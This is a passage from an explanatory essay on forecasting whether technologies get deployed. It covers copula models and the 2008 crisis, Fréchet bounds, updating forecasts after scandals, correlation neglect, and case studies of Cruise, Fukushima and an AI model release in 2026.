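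Staudt (2010), in *Tail Risk, Systemic Risk and Copulas*, fitted three copulas with the same overall strength of association to the daily share returns of two large reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers). For increasingly extreme falls, the chance that one share falls that far when the other does approaches zero under the Gaussian copula, 17% under the t copula and 35% under the Clayton copula. The Clayton copula is asymmetric and has no such link between extreme gains. An asymmetric copula may suit deployment forecasts, since a panic can block many releases at once, while a very good year can only let them go ahead.

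Staudt also gives an example with yes-or-no outcomes, in which two reinsurers each have a 3% chance of default. The Gaussian copula gives a 0.4% chance that both default, and three copulas with strong tail dependence give about 1.0%. The chance that neither defaults rises only from 94.4% to 95.0%. A forecaster can therefore worry less about tail dependence when the outcome requires all the conditions to hold than when it relies on backups that rarely fail.

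The correlation often deserves more attention than the choice of copula. In another of Staudt's examples, based on Texas insurance losses from 1986 to 2008, replacing the Gaussian copula with a t copula raised the measure of extreme losses from 1.30 to 1.35. Replacing the ordinary correlation with a rank-based measure, which one unusual year distorts less, raised it further to 1.50 and fitted the data better.

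Forecasters rarely have the data to estimate tail dependence. Even a hundred years of records contain, on average, only one once-in-a-century event. When good estimates aren't available, Staudt recommends relying on expert judgement about how the quantities would behave in a crisis.

### The Gaussian copula before 2008

The best-known use of this model ended badly. Li, then at the RiskMetrics Group, a company that sold risk models to banks, wanted to value contracts that depend on several borrowers. He could estimate each company's chance of default over time from the price of its bonds, but he needed a way to combine these estimates. He wrote that the problem "has no unique solution" and offered the Gaussian copula as a convenient choice. He also showed that CreditMetrics, an existing credit risk model, already used it without the name.

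One of his examples is a contract that pays one dollar if any of five companies defaults within two years. He assumes a default rate of 10% a year for each company and an interest rate of 10%. The contract is worth about 58 cents if the defaults are independent but only 16 cents if the companies always default together, which is the same effect as with the three developers.

Li's paper was about corporate debt, but banks and rating agencies later used Gaussian copula models for pools of other loans, including mortgages. When house prices fell across the United States, borrowers in different states defaulted together, though the models had treated their defaults as only weakly related. Salmon (2009) blamed Li's formula in *Recipe for Disaster*, writing that it became so entrenched and made people so much money that they largely ignored warnings about its limits.

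The inputs mattered as much as the formula. Suppose a bank pools a very large number of mortgages and sells a tranche that loses money only if more than a fifth of the borrowers default. With invented inputs, the one-factor Gaussian model gives these chances of a loss:

| Chance that each borrower defaults | Score correlation 0.05 | Score correlation 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.01% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 2.0% | 12% |

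Doubling the chance of default and raising the correlation to 0.20 in the same formula makes a loss about a thousand times as likely. An analyst who estimated both inputs from years of rising house prices would have used the top left cell, when the true values were closer to those of the bottom right.

Staudt makes a similar defence of copulas in general, blaming the assumptions and simplifications people made when applying them, but he still considers the Gaussian copula unsuitable for extreme events. According to WordDisk's *David X Li*, a copy of an encyclopaedia article, Li said in 2005 that very few people understood the essence of the model.

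Other accounts emphasise how banks used it. *'The Formula That Killed Wall Street'* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2013) draws on 114 interviews with people in the market to trace how the models developed. Their companion article describes how the models became part of communication, risk control and especially the setting of bonuses inside banks. It also covers a smaller episode in 2005, known as the correlation crisis, which gave the market a warning before 2008. The data scientist O'Neil (2012), in *Quants, Models, and the Blame Game*, praised their work for drawing attention to the pressures on mathematical analysts inside investment banks.

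These defences are mostly convincing, but the formula was still partly at fault. It reduces all dependence to one number, which makes it easy to forget how much that number matters, and its Gaussian copula makes joint extremes unlikely at almost any correlation. A deployment forecaster faces the same temptation to estimate ρ from a few quiet years, when no shock has shown how closely the conditions are linked.

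### Limits that hold under any dependence

If the forecaster can't defend any correlation, the marginal probabilities still limit the total. These limits are known as Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. For *n* conditions with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

- The total can't be above the smallest of the probabilities.
- The total can't be below p₁ + … + pₙ − (*n* − 1), or below zero if that is negative.

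In the release, each of the five conditions has a 15% chance of failing. However their failures are related, the probability that all five hold is between 25% and 85%. It is 85% if they always fail together, since at least one then fails 15% of the time, and 25% if no two ever fail together, since at least one then fails 75% of the time.

For the three rival developers, each with a 62% chance of a release, the chance of at least one release is between 62% and 100%. It is 62% if they always succeed or fail together, and 100% if they never all fail at once.

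The range for the single release is wide because it includes some strange possibilities. The total can be 25% only if no two conditions ever fail together, which means a government could never be alarmed enough to block a model that had failed its safety test. A forecaster who is confident that shared causes push all the conditions in the same direction can rule this out. The range then narrows to between 44%, the figure under independence, and 85%.

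Judgements about pairs narrow the range further. In the two-climate example, each pair of conditions fails together about 6% of the time. If the forecaster knows this but nothing else about the dependence, the total must be between 50% and 71%. It is lowest if conditions fail either one at a time or all at once, and highest if they always fail two or three at a time. The forecaster is left with this 21-point range even after learning every correlation exactly.

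The marginal probabilities are usually uncertain too. If each condition has a probability between 80% and 90%, and the dependence is unknown, the probability that all of them hold could be anywhere from 0% to 90%.

Iskandar developed a method for problems with both kinds of uncertainty. It divides the possible values of each input into slices and finds the best and worst result for every combination of slices. A computer then searches all the ways of assigning probabilities to the combinations while keeping each slice's probability fixed. The highest and lowest answers are the bounds.

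Iskandar tested the method on a decision about how many imported animals to check for disease before admitting a herd. The infection rate and the cost of an outbreak were known only roughly, while the accuracy of the test had a precise distribution. He compared 11 sets of assumptions about dependence by calculating the probability that the expected loss would exceed 3 million.

| Assumption about dependence | Probability of a loss above 3 million |
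|---|---|
| All inputs independent | 0% to 48% |
| Gaussian copula within each pair of related inputs | 0% to 46% |
| Unknown dependence within each pair | 0% to 50% |
| Infection rate and cost independent, Gaussian copula for test accuracy, unknown dependence between the pairs | 0% to 53% |

Dependence made less difference here than the paper's emphasis on it suggests. The range was already 48 points wide under independence because infection and cost were so uncertain, and dropping the assumption of independence added at most 5 points. For the release, by contrast, each condition is fixed at 85%, so the unknown dependence accounts for the entire 60-point range. A forecaster should find out whether uncertainty about the individual probabilities or about their dependence widens the range more before trying to reduce either.

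### When to give a range

A range is more honest than a single number when the forecaster has no evidence for preferring one form of dependence and the reader's decision could depend on the choice. Suppose a supplier will build a factory for the new model only if the release has at least a 20% chance. With bounds of 25% to 85%, the supplier can go ahead whatever the dependence. If the supplier needs a 50% chance, the decision depends on ρ, and giving only the Gaussian model's 60% would hide that.

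In that case the supplier could plan for the worst total in the range, or pay for research into how the conditions are linked. Iskandar lists several decision rules for such ranges, including choosing the option with the best worst case, but lets the decision-maker choose among them. That choice depends on how much caution the situation calls for.

Forecasting platforms and prediction markets usually require a single probability. A forecaster can enter a best estimate, publish the range beside it, and state the assumption behind each end. Giving only the range can mislead, because readers may take the midpoint of 25% to 85% as the forecast or think that every value in the range is equally plausible.

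### Choosing a method

The right method depends mainly on what the forecaster knows about the links between the conditions.

| What the forecaster knows | Method | Total for the release |
|---|---|---|
| The main shared causes and their effects | Named causes | 62% with one cause, 55% with two |
| Roughly how strongly the conditions are linked, but not why | One-factor model | 60% at a correlation of 0.5 |
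| How often each pair fails together | Bounds using the pairs | 50% to 71% |
| Only that shared causes push all the conditions the same way | Bounds starting from independence | 44% to 85% |
| Nothing about the links | Fréchet bounds | 25% to 85% |

Named causes are usually better than a latent factor for deployment forecasts, because the forecaster will have to respond to news. After a chip shortage, for example, a latent factor lowers the probability of every condition linked to that factor, including conditions that don't need chips. Clemen and Reilly also think conditional probabilities may suit an expert better than correlations when the expert understands how causes lead to effects, or when the events have only a few possible outcomes. Both are true of most deployment forecasts.

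The one-factor model is more useful when there are many similar conditions and no obvious way to tell their causes apart. An investor forecasting how many of 40 planned reactors will open on time could estimate one correlation from how past delays clustered, instead of spending months listing shared causes.

A forecaster can also combine the two methods by naming the causes likely to appear in the news and using a latent factor with a low correlation to represent any others. The named causes already explain part of the dependence, so the latent factor's correlation should cover only the rest. A forecaster who estimates it from all the clustering in past failures will count named causes, such as the political climate, twice.

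## Revising the forecast after a high-profile event

A forecaster who has named the common causes knows where in the model a piece of news belongs, but must still decide how much to change. The revision takes five steps:

1. State what the event is evidence of.
2. Choose a likelihood ratio for each common cause.
3. Add any direct effect on the world as a separate change.
4. Pass the changes through the model once.
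5. Record what later news would reverse the revision.

The forecaster calculates the new total only in the fourth step. Someone who first decides that the release now feels 30% likely can usually find a likelihood ratio that produces 30%, and the model then adds nothing.

### Choosing the likelihood ratio

In the running example, products fail in both climates, so the evidence about the climate is that a failure became a national scandal. The forecaster should record the event that way rather than as "a product failed". The scandal is unrelated to chip supply, so its likelihood ratio for a shortage is 1.

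The ratio of 8 for the climate is the scandal's 40% chance in a restrictive year divided by its 5% chance in a permissive one. Forecasters can easily overlook the permissive year. If the chance were 40% in that year too, the scandal would provide no evidence about the climate.

| Likelihood ratio for a restrictive climate | Restrictive climate | Total, climate only | Total, climate and chip supplier |
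|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | 20% | 62% | 55% |
| 2 | 33% | 52% | 47% |
| 8 | 67% | 27% | 26% |
| 20 | 83% | 14% | 15% |

If the climate is the only cause, raising the ratio from 2 to 8 lowers the total by 25 percentage points, and raising it from 8 to 20 lowers it by another 13. A ratio of 20 requires a 2% chance in a permissive year, and few people can tell a 2% chance from a 5% chance. Anyone who claims a ratio that high should have records of similar cases to support it.

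A forecaster who thinks 5% and 20% are equally plausible chances for the permissive year should average them. The average is 12.5%, which gives a ratio of 3.2 and a total of 44%. Averaging the corresponding ratios of 8 and 2 instead would give a ratio of 5 and a total of 35%, which is too low.

The ratio of 8 applies to the odds of a restrictive climate, not to the odds of release. Dividing the odds of release by 8 would incorrectly give a 17% probability of release. The scandal's likelihood ratio for release is only about 4.5, because releases can also fail in a permissive climate.

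Some events are evidence about two causes. Suppose the scandal began when an overloaded data centre cut off a hospital's AI system, and the forecaster thinks such an event is 3 times as likely when chips are short. If the two causes' effects on the event's probability multiply, the forecaster can update each cause separately. The chance of a restrictive climate rises to 67%, the chance of short supply rises from 20% to 43%, and the overall probability falls to 21% instead of 26%.

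### Adding direct effects

A one-in-four chance that the scandal also turns a permissive climate into a restrictive one lowers the total from 27% to 21%, as before. The forecaster must apply the likelihood ratio before changing the climate, because the scandal is evidence about the climate in which it broke out. The reverse order would give 14%, because it treats the alarm that followed the scandal as one of its causes.

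An event's direct effect on one condition usually matters less than its effect on the overall climate. Suppose the government responds with a stricter safety test, which lowers the chance of passing from 95% to 90% in a permissive climate and from 45% to 30% in a restrictive one. The overall probability of deployment falls only from 27% to 25%. Some direct effects are favourable. For example, a frightened developer may improve its safeguards, making its model more likely to pass.

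The forecaster then recalculates the total once, starting from the forecasting model as it stood before the event. The change in the climate has already lowered the chance that the government will not intervene. If the forecaster lowers that chance again by hand, in the same proportion, the total will be 20% instead of 27%.

### Recording what would reverse the revision

Before moving on, the forecaster should list a few developments that would change the forecast again, with a likelihood ratio for each. This makes it harder to explain away inconvenient news later. For the release, the list might look like this:

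| News after the scandal | Likelihood ratio for a restrictive climate | Total, from 27% |
|---|---|---|
| The government proposes a licence for all new models | 3 | 13% |
| An official inquiry closes without proposing a law | 1/4 | 52% |
| A rival with the same five conditions releases its model | 1/42 | 74% |

The first two ratios are judgements, while the third follows from the model, in which a developer is about 42 times as likely to release in a permissive climate. A rival's release would therefore more than cancel the scandal's effect on the forecast. Such a release is also easy to overlook because it may not look like news about regulation.

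A friendlier political climate doesn't reverse every direct effect of a scandal. If the scandal has already produced a law, friendlier speeches by ministers don't change it, so the forecaster should watch for a repeal, a court ruling or an exemption.

### The balance test

Before the scandal, the forecast of 62% was the weighted average of two possible revisions, a 12% chance of a fall to 27% and an 88% chance of a rise to 67%. The forecaster can use the same calculation to check a revision, even after an event nobody had listed in advance, by asking how likely the event seemed a month earlier and what the forecast would be if it had not happened.

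Suppose someone cuts the total from 62% to 27% after an event that had seemed 50% likely. The forecast without the event would then have to be above 95%, but the maximum in this model is 77%. An event that lowers the total from 62% to 27% purely as evidence can therefore have had at most a 30% chance of happening.

The test also covers quiet periods. A forecaster who lowers the total to 27% after a scandal but leaves it at 62% if none occurs has an average later forecast of 58%. The original 62% was then 4 points too high, or the forecaster is ignoring the good news in an uneventful year. If the scandal could break at any time, its absence should add about 0.4 points a month. (Other evidence, such as slow progress on the model, may push the forecast the other way.)

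Such a forecast will usually rise in small steps and occasionally fall a long way. The next change will probably be a rise, but the expected change is zero because the rare large falls balance the many small rises.

Forecasters should also account for an event's possible direct effects before it happens. If a scandal would lower the overall probability to 21%, because it might change the climate as well as reveal it, the later forecast averages about 61.5% across the cases with and without a scandal. The original forecast should therefore have been almost a point lower. Forecasters should make the rest of the reduction only if the scandal breaks.

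### How much a forecast should move

The balance test concerns the average of later forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, derive a related rule about how far a forecast should move over time. They use two measures:

- Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability.
- Uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability. It is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%.

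If a forecaster updates rationally, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. The proof takes one line of algebra. For a revision from *p* to *q*, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is:

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

The forecaster already knows *p*, and the balance test requires the average value of *q* to equal *p*. The right-hand side therefore averages zero.

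In an example from the 2019 draft of Augenblick and Rabin's article, someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasts the chance of two heads. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the forecast, which starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the forecast drops to 0%, a movement of 1/16. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

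Once everyone knows whether the developer released its model, no uncertainty remains. The forecast's expected total movement therefore equals its initial uncertainty, which is about 0.235 for a forecast of 62%. The one-day fall to 27% contributes about 0.124, or 53% of that. Seven steps of 5 points would cover the same distance but contribute only 0.0175, or 7%, because squaring gives more weight to large changes.

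The expected movement of 0.235 is an average, so a forecast can move more than that in a given year even if the forecaster makes no mistake. Movement averages 0.32 in years with a scandal and 0.22 in years without one, which gives 0.235 when weighted by how likely each kind of year is. After the scandal, the forecast is 27% and its remaining uncertainty is 0.197, so the forecaster should expect that much further movement.

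Repeated swings that leave the forecaster no more certain are more suspicious. Someone who goes from 62% to 27% and back twice has more than twice the expected movement and is as uncertain as at the start. Even this is weak evidence against a single forecast. Augenblick and Rabin show that a rational forecaster who starts at 50% has at most a 5% chance of exceeding a movement of 2.07, which would take 17 swings of 35 points. Their simulations suggest the true threshold is nearer 1.31, or 11 swings. The test works better on many forecasts at once, and they recommend using its averaged form only when the total movement is at least 3.

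They applied that form to three data sets. A ratio above 1 means the forecasts moved more than the fall in uncertainty justified.

| Forecasts | Size of the data | Movement ÷ fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers forecasting geopolitical events, 2011–2014 | 3,408 people, 291 events | 1.20 |
| Fangraphs, a baseball statistics website | 11,753 games | 0.93 |
| Betfair, a betting exchange, during sports matches | 286,257 contracts | 1.05 |

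The volunteers' forecasts moved 20% too much on average, and 64% of the volunteers moved their forecasts more than their gains in certainty justified. This tendency was fairly stable. Among people who made an above-average number of forecasts, the correlation between excess movement in the first and second halves of the year was 0.71. Random reporting errors could also create excess movement, but they would need a standard deviation of about 13 points when the forecast was near 50%, which Augenblick and Rabin consider implausibly large.

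Betfair's prices came closer to the rational benchmark. When the researchers removed very small trades, the ratio fell to 1.01, although it was still 1.16 for American football. Sports traders may be unusually good at interpreting news because they have seen thousands of goals and can learn how much one should change the odds, which they can't do with national AI scandals. The forecasts from Fangraphs' algorithm moved about 7% too little, possibly because it relied on results from the previous ten years, when the same score may have implied a different chance of winning.

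The ratio rises when forecasters overreact to evidence or give too little weight to the previous forecast, and it falls when they underreact or give the previous forecast too much weight. For example, after the scandal, a forecaster who forgot the initial 20% chance of a restrictive climate would treat a likelihood ratio of 8 as odds of 8 to 1. They would then put the chance of a restrictive climate at 89% instead of 67%, and the total probability at 10% instead of 27%.

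*Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) models this mistake and points out that it can cause supporting evidence to weaken a belief. Suppose the forecaster has correctly reached 67% and then hears a mildly hostile speech with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the forecaster again forgets the earlier figure, the chance of a restrictive climate falls to 60%. The overall probability then rises from 27% to 32%, although the speech should have lowered it.

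### Counting the same evidence twice

High-profile events produce many reports of the same facts. If four newspapers rewrite one press agency's story about the scandal, the forecaster has only one piece of evidence. A forecaster who treated the four stories as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 8, would put the probability of a restrictive climate at 99.9% and lower the overall probability to 2%.

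Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested whether people correct for this kind of repetition. Participants, mostly students at the University of Bonn, estimated the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers each produced an independent estimate of equal quality. One group saw all four estimates, while the other saw the first computer's estimate and its average with each of the other three. Both groups had the same information, because the second group could calculate the four original estimates from the figures they saw. Participants knew exactly how the computers had produced the figures and had to pass a quiz before starting.

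In one task, the first group saw four estimates, 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best answer was their average, 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, which average 9.88. That figure is too high because the last three numbers had each already been averaged with the 12. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second.

The groups' answers differed significantly, in the expected direction, in nine of the ten tasks. The experiments on individual judgement had 234 participants, including 94 who played for triple stakes. At ordinary stakes, people who saw the overlapping numbers earned about €2.70 less, almost half of what the average participant earned for accuracy. Tripling the stakes made people spend longer on the problem but did not reduce the error.

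Enke and Zimmermann also gave each participant a score, where 0 means fully correcting for the overlap and 1 means ignoring it. Their online appendix gives a median of 0.68 for people who saw overlapping numbers and 0.05 for people who saw independent ones. The scores clustered near 0 and 1, so most people either solved the problem or averaged what they saw. Their errors cancelled out over many tasks, but their estimates swung too far whenever the repeated number was unusually high or low. News of a scandal is likewise extreme and widely repeated.

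The mistake almost disappeared when participants had only two numbers to combine. It also became rare when the same people saw both versions of the problem, which drew their attention to the overlap. Most participants could do the arithmetic but had not noticed that they needed to. A forecaster can make overlap easier to notice by listing the original source behind each report, and can then update once per source rather than once per report.

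Some later news is only partly new evidence. Suppose a minister gives a speech attacking the AI industry the day after the scandal. In an ordinary month, the chance of such a speech might be 60% in a restrictive climate and 10% in a permissive one, a ratio of 6. But ministers respond to scandals in any climate, so after the scandal the chances might be 75% and 50%, a ratio of 1.5. Using 1.5 lowers the total from 27% to 21%. Using 6 lowers it to 8%, because it counts much of the scandal's effect twice. A forecaster can avoid this by estimating how likely each new event was in each climate *given the news so far*.

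Market prices can lead to the same mistake. A forecaster might lower the total because of the scandal, then lower it again because the price fell on Kalshi or Polymarket. If traders there had already reacted to the scandal, the forecaster has counted it twice.

### A forecasting agent that checks for overlap

Software that multiplies likelihood ratios also needs protection against double counting. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) built a forecasting agent from a language model that searches the web. The agent first calculates a base probability, using a standard quantitative model where possible. It then lists recent developments outside that model, gives each an odds multiplier, and multiplies the base odds by them. As an independence check, it must merge or drop developments that share a cause.

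The agent forecast whether Apple's shares would close above $300 on 19 May 2026. A model based on the latest price and normal volatility gave a 24% chance. The agent then multiplied the odds by three factors, for weak overnight markets (0.85), repeated failures to stay above $300 (0.78) and strong company results (1.12). This lowered the forecast to 19%, and the shares closed below $300.

The researchers tested the independence check on 37 Polymarket events using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The full agent scored 0.0764, compared with 0.0824 without the check.

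The check made the agent merge factors in 43% of the events, or about 16. In those events, the check lowered the average number of factors the agent used from 2.62 to 1.12, its Brier score from 0.104 to 0.088, and its average total adjustment from 0.244 to 0.153 in log-odds. For a forecast starting at 50%, an adjustment of that size would be a move of about 4 percentage points instead of 6. Cao and colleagues conclude that removing the check made the agent more overconfident. The result fits the theory, but 16 events are too few to measure the benefit reliably.

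The check reduced double counting in the agent's reports but did not eliminate it. Two other language models reviewed the reports. One found double counting at a rate of 5.8% with the check and 12.7% without it, and the other found rates of 8.7% and 12.7%, respectively.

The agent also missed common causes. In forecasting share prices for 22 April 2026, it included news about a ceasefire with Iran only about half the time, though the news was driving a market-wide rally and often appeared in its own search summaries. Because the agent treated each company's shares as a separate problem, it could include the ceasefire in one forecast and omit it from the next. A forecaster with several related questions should update the estimate for the common cause once and apply it to all of them.

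### The case for small steps

*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied how good forecasters revise their views, using 481 questions from a four-year geopolitical forecasting tournament. The main sample was 515 people who had updated at least ten of their forecasts. They changed their forecasts by an average of 20 percentage points and made 2.0 forecasts per question. Superforecasters, chosen from the top 2% each season, changed theirs by an average of 11 points and made 5.1 forecasts per question.

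People who made smaller and more frequent changes were more accurate. The researchers measured each person's updating on half the questions and used it to predict accuracy on the other half. Someone whose typical change was 10 points had a predicted Brier score of 0.33, compared with 0.36 for 20 points and 0.39 for 31 points. These scores run from 0 to 2, twice the range used for Cao and colleagues' agent. Re-entering the same forecast was a mild sign of lower accuracy.

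These results don't imply that a forecaster should shrink every revision. The link between small changes and accuracy was nearly three times as strong for people's first forecasts as for their last. People who started closer to the right answer had less to correct, so their small steps were partly a result of their accuracy. Frequent updating was not linked to the accuracy of the first forecast but was the best predictor of the accuracy of the last, so there is stronger evidence for copying that habit than for making small changes.

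Training provides some experimental evidence for revising forecasts in smaller steps. The tournament's organizers randomly assigned about half of the participants to an hour of instruction in subjects such as base rates and combining information. Scientific American reports that the trained group then made smaller, more frequent changes and became more accurate. The improvement was about 8% to 10% each season. Atanasov and colleagues found that smaller changes accounted for part of the effect, but the training also taught other skills, so the experiment does not isolate the benefit of smaller changes.

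### The case for a large jump

Most of what a forecaster reads during a year is weak evidence, which calls for small revisions. In the running example, a critical newspaper column with a likelihood ratio of 1.25 should lower the total from 62% to 59%. An event with a ratio of 2 should lower it by 10 points, about the size of a superforecaster's average change. The scandal, with a ratio of 8, should lower it by 35 points, to 27%. A forecaster who limited every revision to 11 points would stop at 51%, almost twice the correct figure.

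Forecasters seem to err in both directions. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. This helps reconcile the case for small revisions with the case for large ones, because a person who revises too much after an ordinary speech may still revise too little after a decisive vote.

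The audit of Cao and colleagues' agent found a similar tendency to overreact. Another language model reviewed the agent's share-price forecasts after the results were known. It rated 73% of the adjustments as right in direction and 66% as reasonable in size, and it found overstated adjustments considerably more often than understated ones. Most of the adjustments concerned everyday market news, where overreaction is the more likely error.

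The same paper compares the agent with prediction markets. On 562 Polymarket questions that closed in April and May 2026, the agent, running on GPT-5.4, had a Brier score of 0.123, while the market prices at the same moments scored 0.149 (lower is better). On 220 Kalshi questions, the scores were 0.087 and 0.106. The prices could therefore have been more accurate, but a Brier score does not show whether traders overreacted or underreacted. All the forecasts were made within a week of the outcome, and many were about share prices, so they are a poor guide to how traders price political news months before a deployment deadline.

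The size of the jump should depend on the event's likelihood ratio, not its prominence. A celebrity's warning about AI may lead the news for a week and have a ratio near 1, because celebrities give such warnings regardless of the circumstances. A committee's quiet decision to fund a new licensing office may have a ratio of 10. The evidence on overreaction suggests checking whether the forecast changed too much after the warning and too little after the funding decision.

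Waiting can be reasonable while facts are still arriving. Suppose the first reports of the product's failure have a ratio of 2, and its growth into a national scandal over the next week has a further ratio of 4. The total should fall to 52% and then to 27%, which is also where a single ratio of 8 would put it. But a forecaster who already has all the evidence on the first day should publish 27% immediately, rather than publish 52% and plan to lower it next week to avoid looking erratic.

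## What single events did to real deployment forecasts

To measure how an event changed a forecast, we need forecasts of the same outcome from just before and just after the event. Few real cases provide both. There seem to be no published odds for robotaxis, and nuclear power has only one set of projections a year. The AI releases of 2026 have market prices, but some are based on a few dollars of trading. It is often easier to find out how an event changed the conditions for deployment than how it changed the forecast.

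### Cruise and Waymo

In August 2023 California's utilities regulator allowed the companies Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. General Motors (GM), which owned most of Cruise, had told investors in 2021 that the business could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030, a target to which it attached no probability.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because, it said, the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Two days later Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company laid off about a quarter of its staff in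 December. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Within three months, Cruise lost nearly everything its deployment depended on: its California permit, regulators' trust, its leadership and much of its workforce. Its funding lasted another year. A forecaster who had lowered only the chance of keeping the permit would have left the overall probability of deployment far too high, because Cruise also chose to stop driving in Texas and Arizona, where it could have continued.

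Waymo kept growing after the crash. It reported about 10,000 rides a week in the spring of 2023, 50,000 a year later, and more than 400,000 by early 2026. California's utilities regulator put Waymo's request to expand into Los Angeles on hold in February 2024 but approved it on 1 March, five months after the crash. If the crash had revealed or created a restrictive climate for all robotaxis, Waymo should have suffered most in California.

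The common cause was therefore mostly Cruise itself, and there was early evidence of this. Any robotaxi company's car might handle the aftermath of a collision badly, so on 3 October it was reasonable to lower the forecast for Waymo too. Once the state had accused Cruise of misrepresentation, part of the explanation was a problem that Waymo did not obviously share, and the forecaster could have reversed most of the cut to Waymo's forecast. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report.

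Success at one company may have made success at the other less likely. GM cited growing competition in robotaxis as one reason for leaving, and Waymo had fewer rivals for riders in San Francisco once Cruise had gone. The crash therefore affected the probability that any company would run a large robotaxi service in 2026 much less than the probability that Cruise would. In the example of three AI developers sharing a climate, one scandal sharply lowered both kinds of probability.

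### Nuclear power after Fukushima

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body linked to the United Nations, publishes yearly *Energy, Electricity and Nuclear Power Estimates*. They give a low and a high case for the world's nuclear capacity in future years. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. These were the agency's estimates for 2030, in gigawatts, when the world had about 375:

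| Edition | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 546 | 803 |
| 2011 | 501 | 746 |
| 2012 | 456 | 740 |
| 2014 | 401 | 699 |
| 2016 | 390 | 598 |
| 2018 | 352 | 511 |

The first edition after the accident cut the low case by 8% and the high case by 7%, a small revision for one of the worst accidents in the industry's history. It returned the low case roughly to its 2009 level of 511. By 2018 both cases had fallen by about 36%, and only about a fifth of that fall came in the first revision.

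The slow decline may mean that the agency underreacted in 2011 and corrected itself over seven years, as forecasters who receive strong evidence tend to do. Alternatively, most of the later fall may have had other causes. In those years natural gas became cheap in the United States, governments subsidised wind and solar power, demand for electricity grew slowly in rich countries, and several new reactors ran years late. The agency cited several of these pressures alongside the accident. The yearly figures don't show how much each factor contributed, although the accident alone would not explain why the high case fell by 101 gigawatts between 2014 and 2016 after falling by only 6 between 2011 and 2012.

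In Japan, the Fukushima accident made many of the conditions for running a reactor harder to meet at once. By May 2012, none of the country's 54 reactors was running. To restart, each needed approval under new safety rules, the consent of local politicians, an owner that could afford the upgrades, and often a victory in court. Germany shut eight reactors within months and passed a law to close the rest. China stopped approving new plants but started again in 2012. The accident thus linked conditions strongly within a country and more weakly between countries, much as a fault in one vaccine platform left the other platforms in the pandemic portfolio mostly unaffected.

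The revision was also small because the forecast was for world capacity, which is a sum over hundreds of reactors, and the expected value of a sum does not depend on how its parts are correlated. Losing all of Japan's reactors would remove about 47 gigawatts, or an eighth of the 2010 total, and the first revision was about that size (45 gigawatts in the low case, 57 in the high). A forecast of whether Japan would have 50 reactors running in 2015 would have needed a very large revision in 2011, because it depended on nearly every Japanese reactor running.

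The IAEA does not give probabilities for its cases, but they can still be compared with what happened. At the end of 2024 the world had about 377 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, almost the same as in 2010, so reaching even the low case published before the accident would now require 45% growth in six years. Expectations for later dates have recovered. In 2021 the agency raised its high case for 2050 for the first time since Fukushima, and by 2025 that case had risen from 715 gigawatts to 992.

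### OpenAI's warning about Astra

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had an internal version of its next major model, Astra. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous level in its safety rules. It paused some internal work on the model and tightened its controls. On 3 September, OpenAI began rolling out the model as GPT-6 Astra.

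商傳媒's *OpenAI新AI模型數週內問世* (2026), a Taiwanese news report from 19 August, gives the figures that usually accompany this story. It puts the odds of a release by 30 September at about 78% in July and about 72% in August. The July figure was for a contract on "GPT-6", and the August figure was for one on "Astra", which had no price in July because Polymarket opened it on 1 August. The 6-point difference is therefore not a fall in the price of a single contract.

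Prices for Astra alone look different. The first column below comes from Polymarket's *OpenAI's Astra released by…?* (2026) as of 14 August, and the second comes from 商傳媒.

| Deadline for Astra | 14 August | About 19 August |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August | 13% | not reported |
| 15 September | 40% | 59% |
| 30 September | 78% | 72% |
| 31 October | 89% | not reported |

A week after the warning, traders still thought a release by the end of September was much more likely than not. Over the next five days, the chance they gave to a release in the second half of September fell from 38% to 13%, while the chance of one by the 15th rose by 19 points. Someone watching only the 30 September contract would have seen a slight fall and missed that traders had become much more confident of an early release. On Myriad, a smaller prediction market, traders gave a 39% chance to the week from 31 August to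 6 September, which is when the roll-out began.

Neither source gives a price for the Astra contract between 1 and 7 August, so the immediate effect of the warning is unknown. The older contract, Orrery's *GPT-6 released by…?*, provides better evidence of it. An undated copy shows a release by 30 September at 43%, down 13.5 points in a day. The contract for 7 August had closed and the one for 14 August was still open, so the copy probably comes from the week after the warning.

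If the July figure of 78% was for this same contract, the probability had fallen by 35 points, to 43%. Most of that fall probably came from doubt about the name. Astra would count as GPT-6 only if OpenAI gave it that name or people recognised it as the successor to GPT-5. Dividing 43% by the 78% for Astra gives 55%, roughly the chance traders gave that Astra would count as GPT-6 if released. This assumes that OpenAI had no other candidate for the name and that the two prices come from about the same day. The warning contained no information about the name, so a forecaster who used the GPT-6 price to measure the warning's effect would have overstated it several times over.

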